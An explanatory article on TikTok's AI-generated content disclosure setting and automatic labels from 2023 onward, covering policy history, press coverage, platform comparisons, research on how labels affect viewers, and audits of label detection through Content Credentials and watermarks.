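# TikTok's AI-generated content label and creator disclosure setting, launched in September 2023

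## What TikTok announced in September 2023 and the rule behind it

On 19 September 2023 TikTok, the short-video app of the Chinese company ByteDance, announced a setting that lets creators mark their posts as AI-generated. The announcement, *New labels for disclosing AI-generated content* (2023), also covered a test of labels that TikTok would apply itself and new names for the AI effects in the app. AI-generated content here means images, video or audio wholly made, or significantly edited, with AI. The setting gave creators an easier way to comply with an existing rule that required them to disclose some of this content. TikTok had published the rule in March 2023 in its Community Guidelines, which cover everyone who posts on the app, and it had applied since 21 April.

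Only the disclosure setting was ready for general use, and it began rolling out to creators that week. Switching it on puts a visible notice, the creator label, on the post. The automatic label, an "AI-generated" notice that TikTok attaches, was still being tested. TikTok planned to apply it "eventually" to whatever it detected as AI-made or AI-edited but gave no date, as Engadget's *TikTok now lets creators label AI-generated content* pointed out. TikTok was already adding "AI" to the names of its own AI effects, the in-app filters and generators that use AI to change or create what viewers see. It had also changed its guidelines for people who build effects on its Effect House platform so that they would do the same. TikTok planned to release educational videos about the labels over the following weeks.

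Much of TikTok's announcement invited creators to use the label to "showcase the innovations behind their content". TikTok hoped the label would become as familiar as the badge on a verified account. Creators could put it on anything they had made or heavily edited with AI, realistic or not. The announcement later added that the label would help them follow the synthetic media policy, which covers only realistic content. Creators could therefore use the same setting to show off their work with AI on some posts and to meet an obligation on others, which explains much of the confusion in the press.

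### From banning deception to requiring disclosure

TikTok first explicitly banned deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered media of people or events that could be mistaken for real) on 5 August 2020, three months before a US presidential election. The rule prohibited synthetic or manipulated content that misleads users about events in a way that could cause harm. Vanessa Pappas's *Combating misinformation and election interference on TikTok* (2020) presented it as a clarification, since the guidelines already broadly covered such content. TikTok also had a political reason to look strict. It was considering a sale to Microsoft to avoid a ban by the Trump administration, according to Axios' *TikTok tightens misinformation rules before 2020 election* (2020).

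The rule had changed little by October 2022. That month's version of TikTok's *Community Guidelines* (2022) lists it under harmful misinformation as "Digital Forgeries". A post broke the rule only if it both distorted the truth of events and caused significant harm to the person shown, other people or society. Creators did not have to tell viewers that a video was synthetic.

That changed with the rewritten guidelines of 21 March 2023. Julie de Bailliencourt (2023), in *Helping creators understand our rules with refreshed Community Guidelines*, listed synthetic media first among the key changes. She wrote that TikTok had consulted more than 100 organisations and would give its moderators additional training. *TikTok updates content rulebook as pressure from West builds* (2023), an Associated Press report in The Independent, described the guidelines as existing rules repackaged with extra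 detail. That description understates the change for synthetic media, since the same report lists new restrictions on deepfakes.

The new policy, part of TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023), required creators to clearly disclose synthetic media that showed realistic scenes, whether or not the post did any harm. It defined synthetic media as content that AI technology has created or modified, and realistic scenes as including fake people, places or events that look real. TikTok suggested using a sticker or caption with a word such as "synthetic", "fake", "not real" or "altered". These examples did not include "AI", the term TikTok chose for its own label six months later, partly on the advice of the MIT researcher David Rand.

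The limits of the duty were less clear. The March text covers realistic "scenes", which suggests visual content, while the September announcement restates the rule as covering realistic "images, audio or video". A creator who used a synthetic voice-over with ordinary footage could have read the March text as not applying to the post, but the September wording is harder to read that way.

TikTok banned some synthetic media even if the creator labelled it. It prohibited the visual or audio likeness of any real young person and of any adult private figure. It allowed more for public figures, defined as adults with a significant public role, such as politicians, business leaders and celebrities. Acceptable examples included a celebrity doing a popular TikTok dance and a historical figure in a history lesson. But synthetic media of public figures could not be used for political or commercial endorsements,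 or break other rules, such as those on hate speech or sexual exploitation. A separate clause, similar to the 2020 rule, prohibited edited or spliced material that might mislead someone about real events, whether or not it was made with AI.

A creator could therefore post a labelled deepfake of a film star dancing, but not one of a neighbour. The ban on private likenesses made no exception for consent. Read literally, it even applied to creators who used AI to alter their own faces. TikTok is very unlikely to have intended this, since it supplied AI effects for that purpose. In April 2024, it released a revised rule that barred the likeness of private adults only when the creator used it without their permission (TikTok, 2024).

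Critics linked the March update to political pressure in the US. TikTok's chief executive was due before Congress two days later, and Social Media Today called the changes an effort to ingratiate the company with US regulators, noting that the deepfake rules protected the politicians who might vote on a ban. The timing is consistent with that view, but a consultation with more than 100 organisations presumably began well before the hearing, and TikTok had made a public commitment on synthetic media a few weeks earlier.

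### The February pledge and the August screenshots

On 27 February 2023, TikTok and nine other organisations, including OpenAI, Adobe and the BBC, backed a framework on synthetic media from the Partnership on AI. The Partnership is a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities, campaign groups and news organisations. In its launch statement, *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*, TikTok's head of integrity policy spoke of "increasing transparency and guarding against potential risks".

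*PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, the framework itself, recommends that toolmakers give people a way to disclose synthetic content. Creators should use it, especially where viewers would see the content differently if they knew it was synthetic. Platforms should disclose synthetic content that they confidently detect in users' posts and teach users which kinds they may share. TikTok's September measures follow these recommendations closely, with a disclosure setting for creators, a planned label for detected content and a series of educational videos.

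The pledge had little binding force. Supporters agreed to join a community of practice and contribute one case study a year, and the Partnership on AI said it would not audit or certify anyone. Hany Farid, who researches deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review (2023) that "voluntary guidelines and principles rarely work" and argued for compulsory watermarks on all AI-generated content. TikTok did at least make the recommendation to creators a condition of posting. In its case study, summarised in the Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, the company said it had learned from the framework how people could use synthetic media harmfully, and that it had trouble deciding when to require disclosure. As TikTok's own account, the case study is better evidence of what the company wanted to be seen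 doing than of what it would have done without the pledge.

In the rule's first months, creators had to make their own stickers and captions. The setting became public on 8 August 2023, when the social media commentator Matt Navarra posted screenshots of it. Eliaçık (2023) reproduced the post in *TikTok wants to know* and reported that the switch was under "more options" on the upload screen. Tubefilter's *TikTok says to label your AI content—or else* (2023) quoted the text beside the switch, in which TikTok urged creators to label AI-generated content "to follow our guidelines and help prevent content removal". By the official launch, six weeks after Navarra's post, TikTok had been testing the labels with selected users, Social Media Today reported.

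### How the press read the launch

The Associated Press story *TikTok is launching new tool that will help creators label AI content* (2023), published in The Independent, presented the launch as a step against misinformation. It discussed the setting alongside the European Union's pressure on platforms to label AI-generated material, and correctly described it as help with a policy that already existed.

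Creators had to disclose realistic AI-generated content, but they could still do so with a sticker or caption instead of the new switch. They did not have to disclose clearly unrealistic content, such as a cartoon dragon. Maginative's *TikTok Introduces Labeling Tool for AI-Generated Content* called the labels "optional", while Engadget said that they "aren't exactly optional", which was more accurate for realistic content.

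Several outlets reported the disclosure requirement as new, although it dated from March. TechNode's *TikTok launches a new feature to label AI created content* (2023) said that TikTok "now requires" creators to tell viewers when they have made or edited images, audio or video with AI. This also overstates the scope, since the rule was limited to realistic scenes. The Express Tribune's *TikTok introduces new tools to label AI generated content* (2023) tied the requirement to the new tools and left out the earlier policy. Social Media Today wrote that TikTok "will now require" users to flag AI posts, but gave the March date further down. Tubefilter had also presented the requirement as new when it covered the August screenshots. In March, PetaPixel's *TikTok's New Guidelines Say AI-Generated Media Must be Disclosed* had quoted the limit to realistic scenes correctly but concluded that creators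 must disclose any synthetic media.

Other articles got it right. MediaPost's *TikTok Provides Creators With New Labels For AI-Generated Content* described the policy as several months old. Hypebeast's *TikTok Wants Creators to Flag AI-Generated Content* added that only posts that could pass for real needed a label, though it put the first sighting of the setting in September instead of August. The dates matter for judging TikTok's record because an unlabelled realistic fake from June 2023 already broke the rules, and the company had been responsible for enforcing them for five months when the setting arrived.

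### TikTok beside other platforms in late 2023

*Platforms' policies on AI-manipulated and generated misinformation* (Miguel, 2023) compares five large platforms and shows how unusual TikTok's rule was. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels-based group that studies disinformation, made the comparison in September 2023 and revised it in November, after YouTube and Facebook's owner Meta had announced new measures. The table shows the main differences as of November.

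| Platform | Duty on users to disclose AI content | What the platform banned |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Yes, for realistic scenes, since April 2023 | Undisclosed realistic scenes; likenesses of minors and private adults; public figures in endorsements; misleading edits |
| YouTube | Announced in November 2023 for realistic content, to start "over the coming months" | Manipulated content that misleads users and risks egregious harm |
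| Facebook | Advertisers only, in political and social-issue ads, from 2024 | Edits likely to make people believe that someone said words they did not say; AI-made video that appears authentic; parody and satire exempt |
| Instagram | Same as Facebook | No ban specific to AI; general rules on false information |
| X | None described; X labels some media itself | Deceptively altered or deceptively shared media that is likely to cause serious harm or widespread confusion |

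TikTok was thus the only one of the five that already required ordinary users to disclose realistic AI content. It also now banned synthetic likenesses of private people and minors even when no viewer was fooled, while YouTube, Facebook and X acted mainly against deception, much as TikTok had done since 2020. Meta had joined the Partnership on AI's framework in June, as Axios' *Meta and Microsoft join AI standards group on "synthetic media"* (2023) reported, but its new disclosure rule applied only to advertisers, so companies that shared the pledge could evidently adopt quite different rules.

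Social Media Today and MediaPost called TikTok the first platform with a specific tag for AI-generated content, and TikTok later made a similar claim in *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*. The survey supports this claim for tags that creators apply themselves. Labels on manipulated media already existed, such as the "altered content" notice Facebook put on posts that its fact-checkers had rated false or partly false.

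Miguel thought the common cause was the European Union's request in June 2023 that signatories of its Code of Practice on Disinformation, including TikTok, label AI-generated content. She was cautious about labels, arguing that platforms can hardly moderate what they cannot detect and that labels should complement other measures. She also asked how far a label would protect a post from harsher penalties. TikTok's written rules partly answered this, since they banned deepfakes of private people even when labelled.

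The other platforms have since moved towards TikTok's position. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform rules, found 18 platforms with principles on disclosing or labelling AI-generated content. Six of them, including TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, emphasised disclosure out of concern that realistic media may mislead users. TikTok's own test for what must be labelled has barely changed. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), which inspected the policy in August 2026, reports that creators still had to label AI content that showed "realistic-looking scenes or people".

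## The creator's disclosure setting and the wording of the label

A creator who wanted to mark a post as AI-generated had to do so before publishing it. According to TikTok's help page as of mid-2024, creators did this by tapping "More options" on the Post screen, turning on the "AI-generated content" setting and tapping "Post". Creators who never opened that menu could publish without seeing the setting. Tubefilter (2023) noted that in the screenshots from August 2023, the setting was just below the section for disclosing advertising.

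In the test version, turning on the switch opened a pop-up, which The Verge described from a video Matt Navarra had shared. The pop-up contained a reminder to label AI-made content showing "realistic scenes" and repeated the removal warning shown beside the switch. Creators saw this fuller explanation only after turning on the switch, so those who did not know the rule had to learn it from one line in a menu.

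Viewers then saw the words "Creator labeled as AI-generated", which Social Media Today quoted from TikTok's launch images. Sato reported in The Verge that the notice appeared below the creator's username. The wording presents the label as the creator's own statement, while TikTok's automatic label reads "AI-generated". In November 2025, TikTok (2025) reported that it had added more context to its labels about whether they came from the creator, its own detection or one of its AI tools.

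Creators could not change the label after posting. TikTok said that turning on the setting would not affect a video's distribution, as long as the video followed the Community Guidelines.

### What creators could label and what they had to disclose

TikTok encouraged creators to label any content that AI had wholly made or significantly edited, but required them to disclose it only if viewers could mistake it for real.

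TikTok's help page counted an edit as significant if it showed a video's main subjects doing something they had not done, such as dancing, or saying something they had not said, for example with a cloned voice. Edits that made them unrecognisable, such as face-swaps, also counted, but minor corrections to real footage did not. Because these examples all concern the main subjects, none covers a creator using AI to add smoke to a real city skyline, although the same page lists altered scenes of real events as AI-generated content.

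TikTok's encouragement to label and its requirement to label are also inconsistent for small edits. The help page defines AI-generated content as anything that machine learning has generated or modified, and requires a label on all such content if it is realistic. Taken literally, this rule required a label on a selfie that AI had slightly sharpened, even though TikTok did not encourage labels for edits that minor. TikTok presumably meant to require labels on edited content only when the edits were significant.

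TikTok's first definition of "realistic" gave little detail, and Tubefilter complained in August 2023 that the term was unclear. The March definition was still in force at the end of 2023, according to the copy attached to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2024), a filing with the state's attorney general. The guidelines TikTok released in April 2024 offered a more usable test of whether the content would lead someone to believe that the person was real or that the event had happened. TikTok gave the style or quality of a photograph or video as an example.

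Creators could also meet the disclosure requirement with a caption or sticker. The rule in the California filing listed only these methods, and TikTok did not add the new label to the rule until April 2024. TikTok was stricter about advertising. Creators paid to promote a company's product had to use TikTok's branded content tool, and could write a caption instead only in regions without the tool. Most paid posts therefore carried a standard notice, while creators could choose almost any form for an AI disclosure.

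These definitions help explain why TikTok told the Partnership on AI that it had trouble deciding when to require disclosure. Partnership on AI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024), which reviews TikTok's case study and ten others, gives little detail on how the company settled the question, though it reports TikTok's general aim of supporting creative expression while limiting harm. The dating app Bumble gave a concrete borderline case, a member whose altered profile photo shows them somewhere they have never been. The Partnership listed clearer thresholds for what is "synthetic enough" to need disclosure as an improvement for a future version of its framework.

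It also recommended labelling creative uses of synthetic media by default, because they can cause harm their makers did not intend. This goes further than what TikTok requires of creators and is closer to what it invites them to do. However, the voice-cloning company Respeecher reported creators' concerns that labels could disrupt a story or interfere with artistic expression.

In May 2024, Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on posts across its platforms, but it set the threshold too low. The label also appeared on content with only minor AI edits, which surprised many creators, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info", according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*.

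The threshold for disclosure is also a problem in EU law. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) counts it among the most difficult questions about labelling. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2026, summarised in *Drowning in AI Slop*, exclude standard edits such as cropping and colour adjustment, but include changes to faces and the insertion or removal of objects. This threshold is close to TikTok's, but it would more clearly cover the smoke over the skyline.

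### Four posts under the rules of 2023–24

The table shows how the rules apply to four posts. The answers for the TikTok effect and the real footage come from the mid-2024 help page.

| Post | Did the creator have to disclose AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic video of a politician with an AI-cloned voice | Yes | Viewers could take the speech for real |
| AI cartoon | No, but TikTok encouraged a label | AI made all of it, but it does not look real |
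| Clip made only with a TikTok AI effect | No | The name of the effect already gives viewers the context |
| Real, unaltered footage with the creator label | No, and the label could get the post removed | Misleading use of the label violates TikTok's Terms of Service |

The ban on endorsements applied to the politician's video, even with a label, if the cloned voice recommended a candidate or a product. A labelled clip in which the politician announces an invented policy is harder to judge. The separate ban on misleading edits might apply, but TikTok did not explain whether a label was enough to keep a clip from being misleading. From May 2024 TikTok also banned content that falsely showed public figures being bullied or receiving an endorsement.

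TikTok confirmed that creators did not have to label cartoon-style AI content unless it broke another policy, such as those on impersonation and misinformation (Goldman, 2024, *TikTok will automatically label AI-generated posts using Adobe’s Content Credentials*). The ban on likenesses of private people was another such policy, and in 2023 it applied to all synthetic media, realistic or not. TikTok could therefore still remove an AI cartoon of a recognisable neighbour, even though it needed no label.

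The exemption for TikTok's own effects applied only if the creator had used no other AI tool. It covered even realistic results, so it relied on viewers noticing and understanding the effect's name. TikTok put "AI" in those names, which made it more plausible that viewers would do so.

The restriction on labelling real footage guards against attempts to discredit it. Someone could, for example, mark a genuine video of police violence as AI-generated so that viewers dismiss it. TikTok prohibited only "misleadingly" labelling unaltered content, which seems to leave room for honest mistakes. But creators could not change the label after posting, so to correct a mistake they would presumably have had to delete the video and post it again.

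### Why the label reads "AI-generated"

TikTok consulted David Rand and its Safety Advisory Councils about the labels. Rand, Ziv Epstein, Cathy Fang and Antonio Arechar had surveyed more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China about the terms that a label might use. Eastwood writes in *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* that the researchers randomly assigned each participant one of nine terms, showed them descriptions of 20 types of content and asked whether the term applied to each.

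Participants most closely associated "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" with content made using AI. They associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" alone with content that could mislead people, whether or not it was made with AI. The results were similar across age, gender, education, digital literacy and familiarity with AI, but differed more by language for some terms. Chinese speakers linked "artificial" with human involvement, while the word suggests automation in English, Portuguese and Spanish.

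Survey participants did not closely associate "synthetic" or "not real" with either AI or deception, yet TikTok had been suggesting both terms to creators since April. The nine terms in the survey did not include the rule's other suggestions, "fake" and "altered". The new label solved the problem for creators who used the switch. However, TikTok's guidelines still included the old suggestions at the end of 2023, so a creator could comply by writing "synthetic" on a video, even though many viewers might not have connected that word with AI.

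The survey measured understanding. It did not test whether people believe an actual post less when they see a label on it, and it could not settle what a label should be for. *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, a policy brief from MIT, distinguishes the goal of telling viewers how content was made from the goal of making it less likely to mislead them. TikTok pursued both goals with one label. It required disclosure of realistic content because of the risk of deception, but the label's wording describes only how the content was made. A fake speech by a president and a cartoon of a dancing cat could therefore carry the same one.

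Goldman pointed out that viewers may not know whether "AI-generated" means that AI made the whole video or only edited it. TikTok's creator label covered both, so it could appear on an entirely artificial scene or on a real interview with one sentence in a cloned voice.

### What the label does to belief and engagement

Rand and several colleagues later tested labels on actual posts. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compares labels about process with labels about harm in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. The first ran in October 2023, a few weeks after TikTok launched its label, and the second ran that December. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and others saw it with a label in a small banner below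 the image. Participants rated how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post and then, after an unrelated task, how much they believed its claims.

The label closest to TikTok's, "AI-Generated", had a modest effect in the first experiment, lowering belief by 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary). "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23, although the difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, a label that disclosed the use of AI and warned that the image could mislead people had a sizeable effect, lowering belief by 0.34, but combining the two messages did not make either one more powerful.

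The label "AI-Generated" had almost no effect on whether participants said they would share, like or comment on the post. Their stated willingness to share it fell by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, and neither drop was statistically significant. In the first experiment, the three labels that did not mention AI did reduce stated willingness to share and like the post. Participants rated "AI-Generated" as better than "False" at explaining how the image was made. TikTok's wording therefore suits a platform that wants to inform viewers without discouraging engagement, but it is a weak choice for limiting the spread of fakes.

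Other experiments also found that labels had limited effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had few broader effects. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) found that policy messages were just as persuasive when people knew AI had written them.

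The effects on TikTok could well be smaller than in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues. Some of their participants said they missed the banner at first, even on a single still image, whereas TikTok's notice is a line of small text on a moving video in an endless feed. The researchers also used only misleading images, so their results are weak evidence of how viewers respond to labels on harmless entertainment. They did not test the words "Creator labeled as", which might make viewers trust the creator more for being open, or trust the label less because TikTok has not vouched for it.

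If people come to expect a label on AI content, they may also assume that an unlabelled video is real, an effect researchers call implied authenticity. Wittenberg and colleagues raised this risk without testing it. They also warned that wrongly applied labels, including false disclosures by creators, could weaken trust in authentic material, which supports TikTok's restriction on labelling real footage. *Drowning in AI Slop* cites several studies, most of them from 2026, reporting that labels can increase belief in misleading AI content that does not carry one and reduce belief in true claims that people make with AI content. Self-disclosure is particularly vulnerable to the first problem, because honest creators' labels may make unlabelled fakes more convincing.

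Honest creators may also lose engagement by labelling their posts. *Drowning in AI Slop* cites two 2026 studies that found engagement can decline on posts with an AI label, one by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer and the other by Carney, Riveros and Tully. The 2023 experiments seem to conflict with this result, but they are weak evidence that creators can use the label without losing likes or shares, because participants only reported what they would do with one post.

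Such losses would also make TikTok's assurance about distribution less valuable. Its recommendation system uses likes, shares and comments, according to the guidelines in TikTok's California filing. If viewers respond less to labelled videos, the system will probably recommend those videos to fewer people, even if TikTok applies no penalty for the label itself. Gutelle (2026) doubted that TikTok's efforts to teach users about AI would achieve much while the app made AI videos easy and profitable to post. For creators of AI cartoons, the label is optional and may reduce views. Creators of realistic AI videos have to weigh the same possible loss of views against the chance that TikTok will notice a missing label and remove the post.

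## Renamed AI effects and automatic labels

When creators leave the disclosure setting off, viewers depend on the labels TikTok applies itself. These labels are easiest to get right for content made inside the app, because TikTok knows which effect a creator used and does not have to detect the use of AI.

### Effects inside the app

TikTok already put an effects label on videos made with its filters. In September 2023, it said it was adding "AI" to this label and to the names of its AI effects, so that viewers unfamiliar with an effect could still see that AI was involved. TikTok did not explain how it would check that outside designers on Effect House followed the same naming rule.

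The change followed complaints about Bold Glamour, a filter that TikTok had quietly released early in 2023. The filter blended the user's face in real time with an AI-generated ideal of a supermodel, according to The Star's *Warnings over AI and toxic beauty myths dog TikTok’s Bold Glamour filter* (2023). PetaPixel's *Hyper-Realistic AI Face Filter Shocks TikTok Users* (2023) described a video with more than 8.6 million views in which the creator Rosaura Alvarez complained that "you can't even tell it's a filter anymore".

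TikTok would not say whether its Bold Glamour filter used AI. It had announced several generative AI effects that February, including an eyebrow eraser, but it ignored repeated emails from The Verge about Bold Glamour, as gHacks' *The Great TikTok Debate* reported. The Verge headlined its article *Why won't TikTok confirm the Bold Glamour filter is AI?* When TikTok announced new names for its AI effects six months later, it did not mention Bold Glamour or list the effects it was renaming.

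Renaming an effect also doesn't inform viewers if the video carries no effects label. In another clip, Alvarez showed that a user could upload a Bold Glamour video without disclosing the filter, PetaPixel reported. Viewers could see such a video with no notice, because TikTok later explained that its disclosure rule exempted clips made only with its own AI effects.

### A promise without a method

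TikTok had promised only to test an automatic label for content made elsewhere and to apply it "eventually". It did not say how it would detect AI-made content, how many posts the test covered or how often it expected to be wrong.

Detection is hard when the tool that made a file left no signal in it. The platform must then judge from the pictures and sound alone, usually with a classifier, a program trained on examples of real and AI-made media. Each new generator can leave different traces, and a classifier that catches more fakes will usually also flag more genuine videos. People struggle too. The three annotators who sorted posts for *Drowning in AI Slop* all had substantial experience with AI-generated content, yet they found no clear signs of AI in five posts that carried an AI label. It is unclear whether the annotators or the labels were wrong.

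TikTok therefore asked makers of AI tools to build more provenance data (records of a file's origin) or watermarks into their models, writing in its case study for the Partnership on AI that this "would greatly benefit our detection and labeling efforts". Bumble made a similar point in its own case study, but warned that a shared standard would need support from the whole industry. TikTok's request was reasonable, though it moved much of the responsibility for its planned label onto other companies.

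Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights organisation Witness, said makers of AI tools should also supply classifiers that recognise their tools' output, according to ABC News' *TikTok to automatically label AI-generated content*. Such a classifier could in principle still work after someone had removed the provenance data.

### Content Credentials and watermarks

In May 2024, eight months after the launch, TikTok named a method for applying labels automatically. It announced in *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* that it had begun to read Content Credentials, the signed data that record how a file was made. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the standard for these credentials.

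When an AI tool creates a file, it attaches the data and a cryptographic signature that exposes later tampering. When a creator uploads the file, TikTok reads the data and adds its label if it finds a record of AI use. The company started with images and videos and said that audio would follow soon.

The Business of Fashion explained that automatic labelling requires both the toolmaker and the platform to take part. Its example was an image from OpenAI's Dall-E generator, which TikTok would label automatically on upload. TikTok warned that the number of automatic labels might grow slowly at first, since it could recognise only files that carried the data.

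TikTok also planned to attach Content Credentials to its content over the following months. The data would stay with downloaded videos, so other platforms could label them and anyone could look up their origin with C2PA's free Verify tool.

The main weakness of Content Credentials is that they are stored as metadata alongside the picture, not in it. A screenshot or screen recording creates a new file without them, and many programs drop them when editing or exporting a video. People who want to deceive can also remove them or use a tool that never adds them. So although Content Credentials are good evidence that AI was involved, a video without them is hardly more likely to be real.

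In November 2025, TikTok acknowledged part of this problem in *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content*, which said that labels may disappear when people edit content elsewhere or reupload it. TikTok also announced a test of invisible watermarks that only it can read. It planned to add them to content from its own AI tools, such as AI Editor Pro, and to uploads that arrived with Content Credentials. If someone later removed the metadata from one of these videos and reposted it, TikTok could still recognise it.

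TikTok adds the watermark only to content made with its own tools or already identified from Content Credentials. The watermark therefore does not help TikTok find AI content that it would otherwise have missed on first upload.

Keeping the watermark private makes it harder to remove, but it also stopped viewers and other platforms from checking it. TikTok partly changed this in November 2026 by introducing a public checking tool (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls*). People can upload an image or video to see whether TikTok's AI features generated or edited it. The tool is free and works without an account (Elia, 2026, *TikTok lanza un detector de vídeos creados con su propia IA*). Because it looks for TikTok's own watermark, a clip from another company's generator would produce the same negative result as genuine footage.

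Other measures from 2026 target particular accounts or people. In July, TikTok announced a test of better detection for accounts dedicated to AI-generated spam, according to ChannelX's *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee* (2026). Southern (2026) noted in *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* that the test covers politics, financial advice and medical content. That month TikTok was also testing a tool that helps creators find and report unauthorised AI versions of themselves. Priyadarshini (2026) compared it to YouTube's tool in *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*. A version for public figures launched worldwide in November, ahead of European elections in 2027, according to CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). These likeness tools are more useful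 for enforcing TikTok's bans on deepfakes than for labelling, since a permitted AI video may not show a real person.

TikTok's new seat on C2PA's steering committee may matter more for the automatic label. One likely reason labels fail is that companies use the C2PA standard differently, and C2PA (2026) said TikTok would help guide the standard's technical development.

### When the automatic label is wrong

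By August 2026, TikTok's automatic label read "Contains AI-generated media", according to *Drowning in AI Slop*. Viewers who tapped it on a phone sometimes learned whether the content was "AI-generated" or "AI-modified", and sometimes got no more detail. This partly answers the complaint that "AI-generated" did not distinguish a fully artificial video from an edited one. Content Credentials were supposed to supply a video's history, but Fortune (2024) pointed out that viewers would have to know how to look for it.

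A wrong automatic label is potentially worse for creators than an unnecessary label they added themselves, because they did not choose the automatic one. In its 2023, 2024 and 2025 announcements, TikTok mentioned no way for creators to remove an automatic label. YouTube lets creators remove labels applied by its internal detection system, but not labels based on more reliable signals. That distinction seems sensible, because creators have more reason to appeal a classifier's guess than a signed record from the tool that made the file.

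A label can mislead even when it is based on an accurate signal. Meta's "Made with AI" notice on lightly edited photos was true in a narrow sense, but it suggested that AI had made the whole picture. Meta and YouTube have also labelled some human-made posts as AI-made, according to AI Directory's summary of an article in The Verge. TikTok could likewise mislead viewers if it labels every file whose data indicate AI use, however minor the edit. The option to show "AI-modified" reduces this problem but does not remove it.

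### Testing the label with AI-made files

Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, is one of two groups that have tested TikTok's automatic label by uploading files they knew were AI-made. In its first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. TikTok labelled content from its own in-app tool but none of the other AI videos. It had announced almost a year and a half earlier that it would read Content Credentials. TikTok, Meta and Pinterest did not dispute the findings and said labelling would improve over time.

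TikTok did better in the second audit, in March 2026. Indicator created more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and TikTok labelled about a third of those posted there. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Whether a file got a label depended on the tool that made it, the platform and the device used for the upload.

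Toolmakers were partly to blame. Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to files from its Meta AI tool, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explained that Meta instead recorded the use of AI in ordinary photo metadata, and that TikTok, LinkedIn and YouTube did not recognise these images. OpenAI and Google both used Content Credentials, but in different versions, which some platforms read inconsistently. IPTC recommended that AI tools use both kinds of metadata. It has an interest in this advice because one of them is its own format, but using both would make labels less dependent on which format a platform reads.

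*Drowning in AI Slop* reports the most detailed results for TikTok. On 21 September 2026, the researchers used each of ten popular AI tools to make a "hyperrealistic" image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools could produce only one of the two, so there were 17 files. The researchers checked each file for AI signals, uploaded it to TikTok as a public post from an empty account, and looked for an automatic label 24 hours later. TikTok had labelled 10 of the 17.

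| AI tool | Machine-readable signals in the files | Video | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapCut | Content Credentials | Labelled | Labelled |
| Grok | Content Credentials | Labelled | Labelled |
| Gemini | Content Credentials and Google's SynthID watermark | Labelled | Labelled |
| Adobe | Content Credentials | Labelled | Missed |
| OpenAI | Content Credentials; SynthID in the image | Missed | Missed |
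| Runway | Content Credentials and SynthID | No file | Missed |
| Meta AI | Other AI metadata | No file | Labelled |
| HappyHorse | Other AI metadata | Labelled | No file |
| Kling AI | Other AI metadata | Labelled | Missed |
| Luma | None, only a visible watermark | Missed | Missed |

Missing signals explain only the two Luma failures. Eleven files carried Content Credentials, and TikTok labelled seven of them. The four it missed included both OpenAI files, which Instagram and X labelled. The OpenAI image almost exactly matched the example The Business of Fashion used in 2024 to show how the system would work. The cause could be a difference in how OpenAI writes the data, as IPTC's analysis suggests for other failures, but the test cannot confirm this.

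TikTok also labelled three files that had no readable Content Credentials, from Meta AI, HappyHorse and Kling AI, so it must also use another signal, perhaps ordinary metadata or the detection models it mentioned in November 2025. The Meta AI label suggests progress since March, when TikTok failed to recognise Meta AI's images. But TikTok labelled Kling's video and then missed its image, even though both carried the same kind of metadata, so its detection is inconsistent.

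The sample is too small to give a reliable rate for TikTok as a whole. Even if the 17 files had been a random selection of AI uploads, a result of 10 would fit a true rate between roughly 36% and 78%. The selection was not random, because the researchers chose the tools themselves and used one prompt, one account and one day. They warned that the single account and short period may have affected the results.

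The rise from a third in March to 59% in September does not prove that TikTok improved much. Indicator's March test did not use CapCut, which belongs to TikTok's parent company and accounted for two of the ten successes in September. TikTok labelled three of the five September files from the three companies Indicator used, but five files are too few for a comparison.

Both tests probably overstate how well the automatic label works, because the files went more or less straight from the AI tool to the platform. Many AI videos on TikTok will have passed through an editing program or another app first, and some creators will have removed the signals deliberately. The tests also used only AI-made files, so they don't measure how often TikTok wrongly labels genuine footage.

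TikTok did better when the researchers downloaded their posts. It was the only platform that consistently embedded signals from its own AI labels in the files, including Content Credentials that the Verify tool could read. This fulfilled a promise TikTok had made in May 2024. However, the platforms seemed to strip most of the original signals during processing, so an AI video that TikTok fails to label may carry less evidence of its origin when downloaded than it did when uploaded.

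## Enforcement and how much AI content carries a label

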